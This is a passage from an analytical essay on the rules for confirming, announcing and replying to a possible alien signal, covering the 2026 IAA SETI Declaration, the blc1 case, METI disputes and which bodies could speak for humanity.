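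The committee then voted in December 2025 and January 2026. *A new version of the SETI protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2026) reports "a very high approval rate among voters" but gives no figures for approval or turnout. The Board of Trustees of the International Academy of Astronautics (IAA) adopted the text afterwards. The IAA (2026) stated in its press release that the process "involved more than 350 SETI researchers and practitioners", but roughly that many were invited, and fewer than one in ten of them replied.

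This was still a wider consultation than the one in 2010. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Minutes of Meeting held Thursday 30 September, 2010* (2010) list twelve people at a two-hour meeting in Prague that also covered other business. They approved that version unanimously, and one or perhaps two people voting by email abstained.

The task group also decided that nobody would sign the new Declaration. Garrett and colleagues explain that it should be the collective responsibility of the SETI community. The decision also makes practical sense, because the discoverer will more than likely be an astronomer looking for something else, as Garrett told Cooper, and such a person would never have signed a SETI document. But without signatures, an observatory that ignores the rules can truthfully say that it never agreed to them. Under the 1989 text, the IAA was supposed to circulate a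 list of parties every year, so an outsider could find out whether an observatory had promised to follow the rules.

### What such a process can legitimise

Thirty responses are not many, but the number matters less for some principles than for others. For example, whether a second telescope should check a signal is a technical question, which twenty well-informed radio astronomers can answer better than a referendum could. The low response rate is also hard to interpret, because people who were content with the draft had little reason to respond.

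The rule on announcements is more political, because it determines who learns of the discovery and when. The scientists' position is fairly easy to defend, since telling everyone at roughly the same time favours no government or company. They would need a much stronger mandate for a rule that kept the public waiting while a small group prepared.

The process cannot give the IAA authority over people outside the profession or show that the public has agreed to anything. In the University of St Andrews' *Take me to your lawyer*, the Durham law professor Michael Bohlander argues that scientists and companies cannot be left to revise these frameworks alone and that the work "must involve democratically legitimised political actors". Garrett seems to accept much of this. He told Cooper that astronomers should stick to looking for evidence and that scientists are no better placed than anyone else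 to decide what should happen after a discovery.

### Who would advise the discoverers

Principle 6 provides for a Post-Detection Sub-Committee, which would "assist and advise" after a confirmed detection and help the public and other scientists interpret it. Its members should come from several countries and include experts in science, ethics, law, social science and communication. It would have no power to certify a detection, release data or give orders.

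The Declaration commits the SETI Committee to "maintain" this body, but it did not exist when the Declaration came out. The International Academy of Astronautics (IAA) announced on 5 June that the committee would "now move to establish" it, and in October Garrett was still describing it as a proposal. The idea goes back at least to the 1989 text, under which the IAA was to keep a list of willing experts from whom it could assemble a committee after a discovery. By 2010 there was a Post-Detection Task Group. According to IAA minutes, twelve of its members had met at that year's congress, two years after the previous meeting. Its chair, Davies, wanted it to think less about "the Big Day" and more about the long-term effects on society. A volunteer body that may wait decades for its first real task is hard to keep going, and Garrett and colleagues write of "reconstituting" a sub-committee, which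 suggests that the earlier group had lapsed.

The SETI Post-Detection Hub at the University of St Andrews, which opened in November 2022, is another possible source of advice. It brings together researchers from the sciences and humanities to work on impact assessments, protocols and draft treaties, and Durham Law School later joined as a host. In *SETI Post-Detection Futures*, written on the Hub's behalf, Genevieve, Kovacevic and colleagues (2025) counted 46 members and endorsers. They urged NASA to help build a response network that could operate across time zones, with trained teams and secure ways of sharing data. They also described future scenarios that institutions could use to rehearse a detection. The Hub may well be better prepared than the discoverers on the first day, but nobody would be obliged to consult it.

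For this year's astronautical congress in Antalya, Türkiye, researchers drafted more detailed guidelines on communicating risk to the public and protecting scientists, according to Garrett. These would replace some older tools, such as the Rio Scale, which the 2010 text recommended for explaining a candidate's importance to non-specialists.

### A real test: blc1

The best evidence of how such rules work in practice comes from blc1, a candidate signal that reached the press before its analysis was complete. On 29 April 2019, the Parkes telescope in Australia was observing flares on Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, and Breakthrough Listen used the same data to search for technosignatures. The data contained a very narrow signal near 982 megahertz that lasted about five hours. Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021) report in *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest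 blc1* that the signal was present when the telescope pointed at the star and seemed to vanish when it pointed elsewhere. No known natural source makes a signal that narrow.

Nobody noticed the signal from Proxima Centauri for eighteen months. According to Scientific American's *Alien Hunters Discover Mysterious Signal from Proxima Centauri*, an undergraduate intern, Shane Smith, came across it in late October 2020. The team looked at the star again on three days in November and found nothing. The Guardian broke the story on 18 December, while the team was still analysing the signal. The SETI Institute traced the news to a leak by a Breakthrough Listen scientist. Team members then spoke openly to Scientific American, and one of the programme's leaders put the chance of a human cause at about 99.9%.

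The 2010 rules, which were then in force, called for "no premature disclosures pending verification", but one person was enough to break that rule. A second rule, that researchers should answer the media promptly and honestly, worked much better. The 2026 text omits the ban on premature disclosure. Its advice to speak up when rumours spread is closer to what the team did and is probably more realistic.

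Sheikh and colleagues explained blc1 by searching the rest of the recording. At other frequencies they found 36 signals that drifted in the same way and another 27 that were mirror images of it. These lookalikes were still present when the telescope pointed away from the star, so they had to be interference. Three of them were separated from blc1 by multiples of about 2 megahertz, a frequency typical of the clock circuits in ordinary electronics. The team concluded that human-made signals had mixed together to produce blc1, and that its strength had happened to rise and fall in step with the telescope's movements. They did not identify the device responsible.

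The team did not need a second observatory to reach this answer. The ideal check would have been a second telescope watching the same target at the same time in April 2019, but by 2020 other telescopes could only look for a repeat. The team's own repeat observations, including a five-day rerun in 2021, also used Parkes. Sheikh and colleagues therefore recommended that two sites observe the same target simultaneously where possible, and published a ten-step checklist for future candidates. It starts by checking whether the instruments were working and ends with new observations using other instruments. The checklist provides a method for the verification that Principle 1 sets as an aim.

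### Case A from first alert to announcement

Suppose the team in Case A wants to follow the 2026 Declaration. Every step below is voluntary under the Declaration, although other rules may make some of them mandatory.

1. The software flags a signal, and the team works through something like the blc1 checklist. Following the Declaration is voluntary here, but scientists have a strong selfish reason to do it, because a false alarm could damage their careers.
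2. The team asks an observatory in another country to look. This is voluntary too, and it involves handing over the star's coordinates and the frequency. The second observatory could publish them or pass them to its government, and the Declaration provides no penalty if it does.
3. The team decides whether to tell its donor and the two governments involved. The Declaration does not call for either. A funding contract or a national law might, and this is the point at which the team is most likely to face a binding obligation.
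4. A rumour reaches the press. The observatory should answer questions honestly and label speculation as speculation. It can voluntarily do so, or it can refuse to comment.
5. The second observatory finds the signal, and the investigators discuss whether it is alien. They should not treat it as confirmed unless they agree. If one group holds out, the others can still call a press conference, and the Declaration has no procedure for settling the dispute.
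6. The team announces the discovery and informs the Secretary-General. This is voluntary as well. If the team told only its donor, it would breach the Declaration's standards but not necessarily any law.
7. The team deposits the data in two countries and asks for protection of the frequency. The first part is voluntary. The second depends on governments, which can decline.

The early steps largely enforce themselves, even though the process looks fragile on paper. Without an outside check, a team will struggle to convince anyone, and asking for one means giving up sole control of the data. The weakest point is step 3, where a donor or government with legal power over the team might learn of the signal before the public does.

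### Case B: when confirmation never comes

The unexplained heat in Case B fits the 2026 definition of a technosignature. Independent checking would be easy, since the star would still be there the following year and several telescopes could measure it. But these measurements could only show that the heat is real, not what causes it.

Case B presents almost the reverse of the problem with the Wow! signal, a burst of radio noise from 1977. EarthSky notes that astronomers heard that signal only once and never fully confirmed it. In Case B, they could repeat the observation for decades and still disagree about what it meant.

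The duty to inform the Secretary-General begins only with confirmation, so in Case B it might never begin. Astronomers could still publish the anomaly in an ordinary journal, as long as they labelled any talk of aliens as speculation. The 1989 text was clearer about this. A discoverer who could not confirm that the evidence was alien could publicise it like any other unknown phenomenon. Its test was also a little easier to meet, because alien intelligence only had to be the most plausible explanation. Under the 2026 test, a few sceptics among the investigators could hold up confirmation indefinitely, and the text does not define who counts as an investigator.

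Researchers looking for simpler forms of life face a similar difficulty. *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025), a paper on disputed evidence from a distant planet, notes that astrobiology's standards of evidence build on several principles from the SETI protocols. Such standards can limit what scientists claim, but they cannot determine when governments should start to act. In Case B, the astronomers' rules would not help a government that had to decide whether a 60% chance of alien industry was enough to call an international meeting.

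## Who may send a message or a reply

If governments did meet about a detection, they would have to discuss whether to reply. The scientists' rules have included a clause on replies since 1989. In every version, researchers are asked to wait before replying, but the versions differ on what they should wait for.

### The reply clauses of 1989, 2010 and 2026

| | 1989 | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
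| When the clause applies | After a signal or other evidence of alien intelligence | After the confirmed detection of a signal | After any confirmed detection of alien intelligence |
| What must come before a reply | International consultations | Seeking a representative body's guidance and consent | The outcome of international consultations |
| Who would be involved | Not specified | A body such as the UN | The UN and other broadly representative bodies |
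| Procedure | Left to a separate agreement | Not mentioned | Left to a separate agreement |

The 1989 text from the International Academy of Astronautics requires only that consultations take place. A team could consult widely, hear only objections, and still transmit without breaking the rule. The 2010 version, which the SETI Institute reproduces, is the only one that mentions consent. Under its literal wording, signatories should seek consent but need not obtain it. But seeking consent would be pointless if they could ignore a refusal, so it is more natural to read the text as requiring them to obtain it.

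The IAA dropped the word "consent" in 2026. Researchers should now cooperate with consultations on whether to reply and what to say, and send nothing "pending the outcome". Presumably they should then follow the outcome, though the clause does not require it. The clause also sets no deadline and does not make clear what counts as an outcome if governments fail to agree.

The versions differ in when the clause applies, and this affects two of the test cases. In Case C, the 2010 wording would not have stopped anyone from trying to wake the silent probe by radio, because it covers only signals. The 2026 wording does cover the probe. In Case B, the 2026 clause might never apply, because confirmation may never come. A message aimed at that star would then count as METI, which a footnote expressly excludes. The 1989 clause fits Case B better, since it covers "other evidence" and does not mention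 confirmation.

The reply clause was still under discussion late in the drafting. According to Garrett and colleagues, the October 2024 draft used stronger wording than the 2010 version, and the August 2025 draft was less stringent. The current clause appeared in the draft of 25 September 2025, and the IAA adopted it unchanged.

The separate agreement on procedure promised in the 1989 text does not exist yet. Garrett said in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI* that he expects the SETI committee's advice to be "don't reply", but the committee has no power to forbid anything.

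### The 1995 draft declaration

The closest thing to an agreement on sending messages is the International Academy of Astronautics' *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995). Its nine short principles are meant for states as well as scientists, and they cover any message to aliens, whether or not anyone has detected them.

Under the draft, COPUOS and other organisations would hold consultations open to all interested states, with room for qualified outside groups, to produce recommendations that reflect a consensus. The UN General Assembly would then consider deciding whether to send a message and what to put in it. Any message would go out on behalf of all humankind, and the public would see it beforehand. Because an exchange could last many years, the draft also suggests considering a long-term institution to manage it.

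Under the draft principles, no state should transmit before the consultations, and states should not cooperate with anyone who ignores the principles. A private sender normally needs a radio licence, so a government that followed the second rule could stop most transmissions from its own territory by refusing licences.

The first attempt to interest governments failed. Michaud (1998) reports in *Policy Issues on Communication with ETI* that the academy's president sent the proposal to the foreign ministers of COPUOS's member states and asked each to consider introducing it there. Some governments showed interest, but none would put it on the agenda. Michaud, a former American diplomat who chaired the IAA subcommittee responsible, concluded that each "would prefer that another government go first".

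The academy then asked COPUOS for much less: a brief mention in the COPUOS report, and a copy of the paper kept at the UN's space office for possible later use (IAA SETI Committee, 2000). The astronomer Jill Tarter gave a presentation in Vienna on 8 June 2000, and COPUOS agreed to keep the paper on file. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2000) records a view that the subject deserved serious consideration in future work, "while not necessarily requiring immediate action". The Legal Subcommittee's draft agenda for the following year did not include the subject.

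Ernst Fasan, the Austrian lawyer who wrote the academy's account, declared that "we succeeded!", and the modest request did succeed. *A Report on The IAA Permanent SETI Committee's Review* later claimed "wide international approval" for the protocols. That fairly describes their endorsement by scientific and legal societies, but COPUOS only filed the paper. The 1995 text remains a draft that no government has adopted.

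### The argument for consent

The case for making everyone wait rests on three premises:

1. A reply could affect everyone on Earth.
2. People should have a say in a grave and irreversible choice that affects them.
3. Nobody has been authorised to make this choice for them.

No individual, company or state should reply alone or decide for the rest of humanity whether to reply.

The usual objection to the claim that a reply could affect everyone is that aliens can already detect Earth, because radio, television and military radar signals have leaked into space for decades. In a 2015 debate reported in The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?*, the author David Brin thought the leakage was far too weak for any civilisation to detect at interstellar distances. The astronomer Seth Shostak agreed that human equipment could not detect it from 100 light-years away, because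 the signals would be between a hundred and a million times too weak. But he estimated that receivers improve about a hundredfold per century. If so, aliens one to three centuries ahead of humanity could detect the leakage, and any civilisation able to threaten Earth would probably be at least that advanced.

The star in Case A is only 40 light-years away, so the leakage would arrive about six times stronger than at 100 light-years, but still at least 16 times too weak for equipment like ours to detect. Space agencies also send much stronger beams. Space Daily's *Humanity never chose to announce Earth to the galaxy* (2026) describes a Penn State analysis of NASA's deep-space transmissions from 2005 to 2024. An observer lined up with Earth and Mars would have been inside a beam meant for Mars 77% of the time. But that line moves as the planets do, so any given star spends little time on it.

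Leakage therefore weakens the argument that a reply would give away a secret, but it does much less to show that a reply would make no difference. A deliberate answer tells a particular civilisation that somebody has heard it and wants to talk, and it may contain information, an invitation or a promise. Nobody can put a sensible probability on harm from this. One opponent of transmitting illustrated the problem in HuffPost with an imaginary asteroid that will kill a million people unless it is diverted, where diverting it carries a 1% chance of destroying all life. With eight billion people on Earth, that 1% amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so on a simple count it is better to leave the asteroid alone. There are no such numbers for a message to aliens, which is as much a problem for people who call the danger small as for those who call it large.

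The premise that affected people should have a say needs to be qualified. Almost anything, even an ordinary scientific paper, might affect everyone in some remote way, and it would be absurd to give everyone a veto over all of it. Replying to aliens is different because the stakes might be extremely high and nobody could take the message back.

Sending a message is a form of speech. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to impart information "regardless of frontiers", though its drafters were surely not thinking of interstellar messages. It also permits restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for purposes such as national security or the rights of others. A government could therefore probably regulate powerful transmissions to aliens, but it would have trouble justifying a ban on publishing a proposed reply or arguing for one.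 The recipients would have no way of knowing that individual senders were speaking only for themselves, and Michaud worried that a free-for-all "might cause confusion at the receiving end".

The premise that nobody has been authorised is the hardest to dispute. "Nobody elected us," the scientist in HuffPost wrote, adding that access to a suitable telescope gave him no right to speak for the people of Earth. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that the consequences of a message might arrive hundreds or thousands of years later, when its senders could no longer take responsibility for them.

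Polls are decent evidence that a reply to an alien message could win a vote in Britain. For *SETI and Democracy*, Hatfield and Trueblood (2020) commissioned a survey asking 2,000 British adults how they would vote in a worldwide referendum on replying to such a message. Of these, 56% would have voted to make contact and 13% against. A 2015 YouGov poll of British adults found a much narrower margin, with 46% in favour of communication and 33% against. Neither poll gave anyone the authority to send a reply, and Britain has less than 1% of the world's population.

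A more practical objection is that the consultation might never end. Shostak said of such proposals, "I don't know what the decision metric is". The history of the 1995 draft supports him, since governments could not even agree to discuss a procedure for considering the matter. If "pending the outcome" means waiting for a consensus that never comes, a rule requiring consultation becomes a permanent ban that nobody voted for.

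Silence is also a choice that affects everyone and that nobody has authorised. Humanity might miss out on knowledge, or the other side might lose interest and stop transmitting. However, a government that waits can usually still reply later, but it cannot take back a reply. In Case A, where a single exchange takes 80 years, five years of consultation would do little harm, but fifty would be much harder to defend. The argument for consent is therefore a good argument for delay, but the delay needs a time limit, such as a moratorium that lapses after ten years unless states vote to renew it.

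Hatfield and Trueblood point out that a face-to-face encounter (Case D) would require decisions very quickly, so the global discussion would have to happen in advance.

### Messages before any detection

METI is a harder case, because there is no signal to answer and no known recipient. It is also the only case in which people have already sent messages. *Speaking Out to Outer Space* counts 14 systematic messages between 1962, when the first went to Venus, and 2018.

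Some senders had rather casual reasons. *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part IV* (Williams, 2026) describes a message that two Japanese astronomers sent to the star Altair from a dish at Stanford University in August 1983. They produced it with the comics magazine Weekly Shonen Jump to mark the magazine's fifteenth anniversary. The message had pages on mathematics, the solar system, DNA and evolution, and ended with the word "toast" and the chemical formula for alcohol. Altair is 16.7 light-years away, so a prompt reply would have reached Earth by about 2017.

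Hatfield and Trueblood note that about four people designed the 1974 Arecibo message, whereas half a million users of the social network Bebo helped choose the content of a 2008 message to the star Gliese 581. That made the content more representative, but choosing a message's content is different from deciding whether to send it. Wide participation also does not seem to have become the norm. Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016) describes a private transmission that cost roughly $100,000, much of it from small donations. About twenty people helped to send it, and two of them wrote the message.

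The dispute peaked in February 2015, when a group of scientists and others, including Brin and Elon Musk, called for a "worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion" before anyone sent a message. The SETI Institute had rejected a proposal from Shostak and his colleague Douglas Vakoch to begin powerful transmissions to nearby stars, according to an article on the SETI League's website. Vakoch founded METI International that July. He told Inside Outer Space that sending "intentional, powerful signals" was one of the group's top priorities, and the group sent its message from Norway in 2017.

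Besides the point about leakage, Vakoch argues that other civilisations may be listening without transmitting, and may not respond until somebody contacts them. If every civilisation only listens, none will hear anything. This is a good reason to doubt that silence is always the responsible choice, but it does not establish that one organisation may end the silence for everybody. Vakoch also said in *This Is Why Sending Messages to Aliens Might Be a Good Idea* that the dangers are overstated. Dan Werthimer, a SETI researcher at Berkeley, told New Scientist, in remarks reproduced by NASA Watch, that 98% of astronomers and SETI researchers think METI is potentially dangerous and a bad idea. He cited no survey, so the figure is best read as his impression of strong opposition among his colleagues.

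In the programme for the National Space Society's *METI International Special* (2017), the historian Steven Dick wrote that supporters and opponents of sending messages agree that consultation is needed before a transmission. They disagree about the level at which it should happen. Gertz (2016), in *Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI*, says that Vakoch wanted only the approval of "peers", presumably a few radio astronomers. Peer review is a poor way to make this decision because the risk would affect all eight billion people on Earth.

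Gertz, a former chairman of the SETI Institute's board, also accuses METI's supporters of inconsistency, because they accept that nobody should answer a detected signal without consultation, yet claim complete freedom to transmit before a detection. He says this position has no "conceivable logic". That goes too far, because a message sent to a star with no detected signal will probably reach nobody, while a reply to a known transmitter has a real chance of being received. But people who reply may know at least something about the recipient, unlike people who transmit blindly.

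*Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) sets out three policies. "Precautionary malevolence" supports a moratorium on METI, on the assumption that contact would probably do net harm. "Assumed benevolence" is based on the expectation of a net benefit. The paper proposes a third policy, "preliminary neutrality", under which humanity would both listen and transmit until one of the two succeeded. Although neutral about the aliens' intentions, this policy favours the senders in the dispute over consent, because it lets them continue transmitting.

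Gertz, by contrast, calls METI the "reckless endangerment of all mankind" and wants criminal penalties, preferably under national law, as well as a treaty. His ban would cover deliberate signals to other stars if they are stronger than Earth's general leakage. He doubts anyone would go to prison, because the directors and staff of large transmitters would refuse to take part in a crime. That is plausible, and it suggests the penalties would mainly deter institutions.

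The legal basis Gertz offers is weaker. He argues that Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty already prohibits METI, though he admits that the treaty does not explicitly cover ground-based transmissions. He also suggests the International Court of Justice as an alternative to national courts, but it hears disputes between states and cannot try individuals. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced the law of many American states, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Gertz says that nobody can measure the risk from METI, so a prosecutor bringing a charge of reckless endangerment would struggle to prove that the risk was substantial. A narrower offence of transmitting to another star without permission would avoid this problem, though Gertz expects senders in the United States to challenge any such law on free-speech grounds.

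Any such rule needs a way to separate serious transmissions from trivial ones. In 2005 the Hungarian astronomer Iván Almár proposed the San Marino Scale, which rates transmissions from 1 to 10 by adding two scores. The first, from 0 to 5, measures how far the signal exceeds the Sun's radio output at the same frequency, and each extra point represents a tenfold increase. The second, from 1 to 5, depends on the kind of transmission. A radar pulse with no message scores 1, and a reply to aliens who do not yet know about Earth scores 5. A regulator could require international consultation above a certain rating, but the scale measures how noticeable a transmission is, not whether the recipient is dangerous.

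### One mistaken sender is enough

Leaving the decision to each possible sender would be risky even if everyone involved were careful and well-meaning. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone.

Suppose that transmitting is unsafe, and that ten groups with powerful transmitters each study the question independently. Each group has a 5% chance of wrongly judging transmission safe, and so a 95% chance of holding back. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one transmits. With fifty groups, that chance rises to about 92%.

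This is the chance of a mistaken transmission, not of a catastrophe, since the message might reach nobody. The calculation assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same faulty study, they would tend to make the same mistake, and the chance would be closer to 5%. Real groups probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

If at least six of the ten groups had to vote for transmitting, and their errors were independent, the chance of a mistaken transmission would drop to about three in a million. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that, where there is no vote, anyone tempted to act alone should defer to some extent to the others. If nine groups with the same information have decided against transmitting, the tenth has good reason to suspect that it is mistaken.

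The same arithmetic is an argument against giving everyone a veto. Suppose instead that replying would be a good idea, and that each of the UN's 193 member states has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting. If one objection could stop the reply, the chance of a block would be over 99.9%. That is a strong reason to prefer some form of majority vote to the consensus sought in the 1995 draft.

In Case A, many more people would be able to send a message as soon as the discovery was announced, because until then only the discoverers and the people checking their work would know where to aim. Vakoch expects a "cacophony of responses" that nobody could prevent, and argues that everyone who does SETI therefore already endorses transmissions. He may well be right about the cacophony, but expecting people to ignore a rule is not a reason to think they have the right to ignore it.

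Under the IAA Declaration, researchers should publish their data but nobody should reply, and these two provisions conflict. Gertz suggests keeping the coordinates of the signal's source secret until humanity has decided on an answer. He concedes that this would be difficult because many telescopes would have to help confirm the signal.

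## Who could represent humanity

Gertz would keep the coordinates secret until humanity has decided on an answer, but humanity has no agreed way to make that decision. The reply clause that Garrett and colleagues drafted for the 2026 IAA Declaration directs consultations to the UN and "other broadly representative international bodies". It does not specify which bodies those are or what would make them representative.

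### Four tests of a representative

Representation does not always require an election. Hatfield and Trueblood cite the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who pointed out that a king can represent a nation and so can an ambassador. But anyone who claims to speak for eight billion people needs more than a title. Four tests help to judge such a claim:

- Authorisation: someone entitled to give out the job has given it to this person or body. An ambassador passes because a government made the appointment.
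- Inclusion: the people whom the decision affects have some way to influence it.
- Power to bind: those people, and their governments, have to follow the decision. If a representative promises silence and a private group transmits the next day, the promise was worth little.
- Ability to act in time: the representative can decide while the decision still matters.

The tests often conflict, since including more people usually takes longer. Full inclusion is impossible in Case A, because many of the people who would live with the result of an 80-year exchange have not been born. Crawford (2021), in *Who Speaks for Humanity?*, quotes Michaud's warning that our descendants "will not be able to opt out" of the consequences of messages to aliens. The best anyone can do for them is keep their interests in mind.

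### How the existing candidates do

| Candidate | Authorised? | Includes those affected? | Can bind others? | Can act in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General | Only if a UN body assigns the task | Indirectly, through member states | No | Within hours |
| General Assembly | To discuss and recommend | 193 states, one vote each | Not on a matter like this | Within days, in an emergency session |
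| Security Council | For peace and security | 15 states, five with a veto | Yes | Within hours, unless a veto blocks it |
| COPUOS | To study problems and draft space law | More than 100 states | No | Slowly, by consensus |
| UN Office for Outer Space Affairs | To support other UN bodies | No | No | Can pass on messages at once |
| State where the detection happens | By its own people at most | Only its own population | Within its own jurisdiction | Within hours |
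| Discovering scientists | No | No | No | At once |

The UN Security Council comes closest to having real power over the matter. Under Article 24 of the Charter, member states agree that the Council "acts on their behalf" in keeping international peace and security, and under Article 25 they agree to carry out its decisions. To use its strongest powers, the Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A faint signal from 40 light-years away is not obviously any of these. However, in 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, so the threat need not be military.

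The Council can also restrict private senders indirectly, through national laws. Its Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. A similar resolution could require every state to ban unauthorised transmissions towards the star in Case A. No other existing body could impose such a rule on governments that had not agreed to it.

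Such a resolution would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its permanent members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Those five countries have about a quarter of the world's people, and France, which has less than 1%, could block a decision alone. A permanent member that wanted to send its own reply could veto a ban.

The General Assembly does better on inclusion if one counts states, but it represents people unevenly. Tuvalu, with about ten thousand inhabitants, has the same vote as India, and states with about 8% of the world's population could form a two-thirds majority. Taiwan's 23 million people have no seat. The Assembly's resolutions are mostly recommendations, so it could approve the text of a reply but could not stop a member state from sending a different one.

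People most often imagine the UN Secretary-General in this role, and the essay in The Space Review argues that the Secretary-General would be the best person to negotiate with aliens. One sensible reason it gives is that nearly every state belongs to the UN, so UN leadership might provoke the least opposition. Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty also requires states to report the results of their space activities to the Secretary-General. The essay argues that this implicitly recognises the Secretary-General as humanity's representative, but receiving states' reports does not give the office authority to act for them.

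Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General is the organisation's chief administrative officer and performs whatever other functions the main UN bodies assign. The General Assembly could pass a resolution authorising the Secretary-General to deliver a message. Without a resolution, a Secretary-General can still make a gesture, as Kurt Waldheim did in 1977 when he recorded a greeting "on behalf of the people of our planet" for the records that NASA's two Voyager probes carry out of the solar system. The Charter gave him no mandate to speak for the planet, but there was little reason to object because the greeting promised nothing and will probably never reach anyone. A reply to a known transmitter would be more likely to be received, so there would be more reason to object if a Secretary-General sent one without a mandate.

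### The case for COPUOS

*An International Authority in the Case of First Contact* (de Goede, 2022), a master's dissertation at the University of Pretoria, makes the legal case for having the UN, and COPUOS in particular, represent humanity. De Goede starts from the UN's legal personality, its capacity to hold rights and duties of its own, which the International Court of Justice recognised in 1949. An international organisation has only the powers that states have given it, but de Goede argues that the creation of COPUOS brought space matters within the UN's powers.

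De Goede then draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished two kinds of rules. Primary rules tell people what they must do, such as pay a tax. Secondary rules determine who can make and change the primary rules. De Goede thinks states have accepted COPUOS as the legitimate authority on space. The committee drafted the Outer Space Treaty in the middle of the Cold War, and by 2021 it had 99 member states. De Goede argues that if states accept COPUOS as the lawmaker, its rules on first contact would be valid even if states did not accept each rule separately, and that COPUOS could make these rules before any contact happened.

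This overstates what states have accepted. They have agreed that COPUOS may draft texts by consensus and pass them to the General Assembly, and any resulting treaty binds only the states that join it. The Moon Agreement went through COPUOS and attracted 17 parties. Hart himself doubted that international law had the kind of secondary rules de Goede's argument depends on.

De Goede is more convincing in arguing that COPUOS is a good place to prepare rules. It has legal and technical subcommittees and long experience of negotiating between rival space powers. But it decides by consensus, so one government can hold up a decision, which would be a serious handicap if the committee had to approve a reply.

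### What the UN has done so far

The UN once discussed whether to take on research into alien visitors, at the urging of Sir Eric Gairy, the prime minister of Grenada. In a 1977 memorandum to the General Assembly, he recalled that he had raised the Bermuda Triangle and psychic research there, and had added unidentified flying objects in October 1976. He complained that "certain important national agencies" were withholding much of what they knew. The Assembly took a first decision on the subject in December 1977, and Gairy returned with a fuller plan in 1978.

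The UN General Assembly's *Création d'un organisme ou d'un département de l'Organisation des Nations Unies* (1978) records Grenada's attempt to have the UN study UFOs. On 27 November 1978, Gairy presented a draft resolution under which the UN would carry out and coordinate the research. Three experts working under COPUOS would write guidelines for the study and report back within a year. After consultations, Grenada agreed not to press for a vote, and on 8 December the committee handling the item adopted a milder text by consensus.

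The General Assembly adopted that text as decision 33/426 on 18 December, according to *Recommendation to Establish UN Agency for UFO Research* (2005). The Assembly invited interested states to coordinate their own research into extraterrestrial life, including UFOs, and to report their findings to the Secretary-General. It also sent Grenada's statements to COPUOS for its 1979 session and let Grenada present its views there. The text no longer included the expert group. Gairy lost power in a coup in March 1979, and the UN never created the agency he wanted.

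Decision 33/426 concerned research and gave nobody the job of speaking to aliens. In September 2010, however, the Sunday Times claimed that the UN was about to give that job to Mazlan Othman, the Malaysian astrophysicist who then headed its space office, UNOOSA. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, a News Corp wire service circulated a version of the story, which spread around the world within days.

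UNOOSA called the report that Othman would be the UN's contact for aliens "nonsense", according to AFP's *UN denies naming 'point of contact' for aliens* (2010). The Otago Daily Times' *Otago graduate not alien contact* quotes Othman as saying, "It sounds really cool, but I have to deny it". The office had 27 staff at the time and a General Assembly mandate to promote international cooperation in space. It could have passed an observatory's message to governments, but it had no authority to answer an alien on their behalf.

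COPUOS has recently worked on more ordinary matters. Space4Peace's *Is COPUOS at a turning point?* describes the 2026 meeting of its scientific and technical subcommittee as strikingly operational, with delegates discussing how satellite operators should coordinate manoeuvres and share orbital data. The full committee met in Vienna in June 2026, the month the IAA announced its new Declaration. The United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session* shows that delegates dealt with the committee's future role and working methods, a planned UN space conference and consultation on lunar activities.

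None of those items concerned contact with aliens. The closest item on the schedule in UNOOSA's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026) was a two-hour consultation on sharing information and implementing Article XI. Better reporting might help other governments learn of a discovery like the probe in Case C, but it would not settle who could negotiate over it.

### Referendums, assemblies and elected representatives

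If governments have too narrow a mandate, the obvious alternative is a worldwide referendum. Hatfield and Trueblood think one would be difficult but possible, noting that 614,684,398 people voted in India's 2019 general election. A world vote would involve several times as many people, including those in countries that do not hold free elections.

The result of a referendum can also depend on who writes the question. "Should humanity answer?" might get a different result from "Should humanity answer before it knows who is there?" A deeper problem is that the losing side might not accept the result. Losing voters normally do so because they see themselves as part of one political community, which theorists call a demos, and Hatfield and Trueblood note the worry that no global demos exists. Britons who lost a national referendum would still share a parliament with the winners and could campaign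 to reverse the policy, but a radio message can't be recalled once it is sent.

A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group whose make-up reflects the wider population. Its members can hear from experts and argue with each other before deciding, which referendum voters rarely do. In a world assembly of 1,000 people, chosen in proportion to population, about 350 would come from India and China, and most UN member states would have one member or none. This would correct the General Assembly's bias towards small states, but their governments would probably object. Hatfield and Trueblood think assemblies are a reasonably efficient way to consult people but lack the broad legitimacy of mass participation.

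Elected representatives already have mandates, but not for dealing with an alien intelligence. Working through the UN would involve governments that vary enormously in how democratic they are. A new group of representatives elected specifically for contact might move faster, but Hatfield and Trueblood expect its decisions to seem less legitimate because few people would have heard of it.

They prefer a mixture in which scientists nominated by regions of the world, not by individual countries, would lead the process, and polls and citizens' assemblies would give the public a say. Ideally, politicians who specialise in science, such as chairs of parliamentary science committees, would also take part. This would probably produce a well-informed recommendation, but they do not explain who would authorise the regions to nominate anyone, or why a government that disliked the recommendation would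 have to follow it.

### Whom the public would trust

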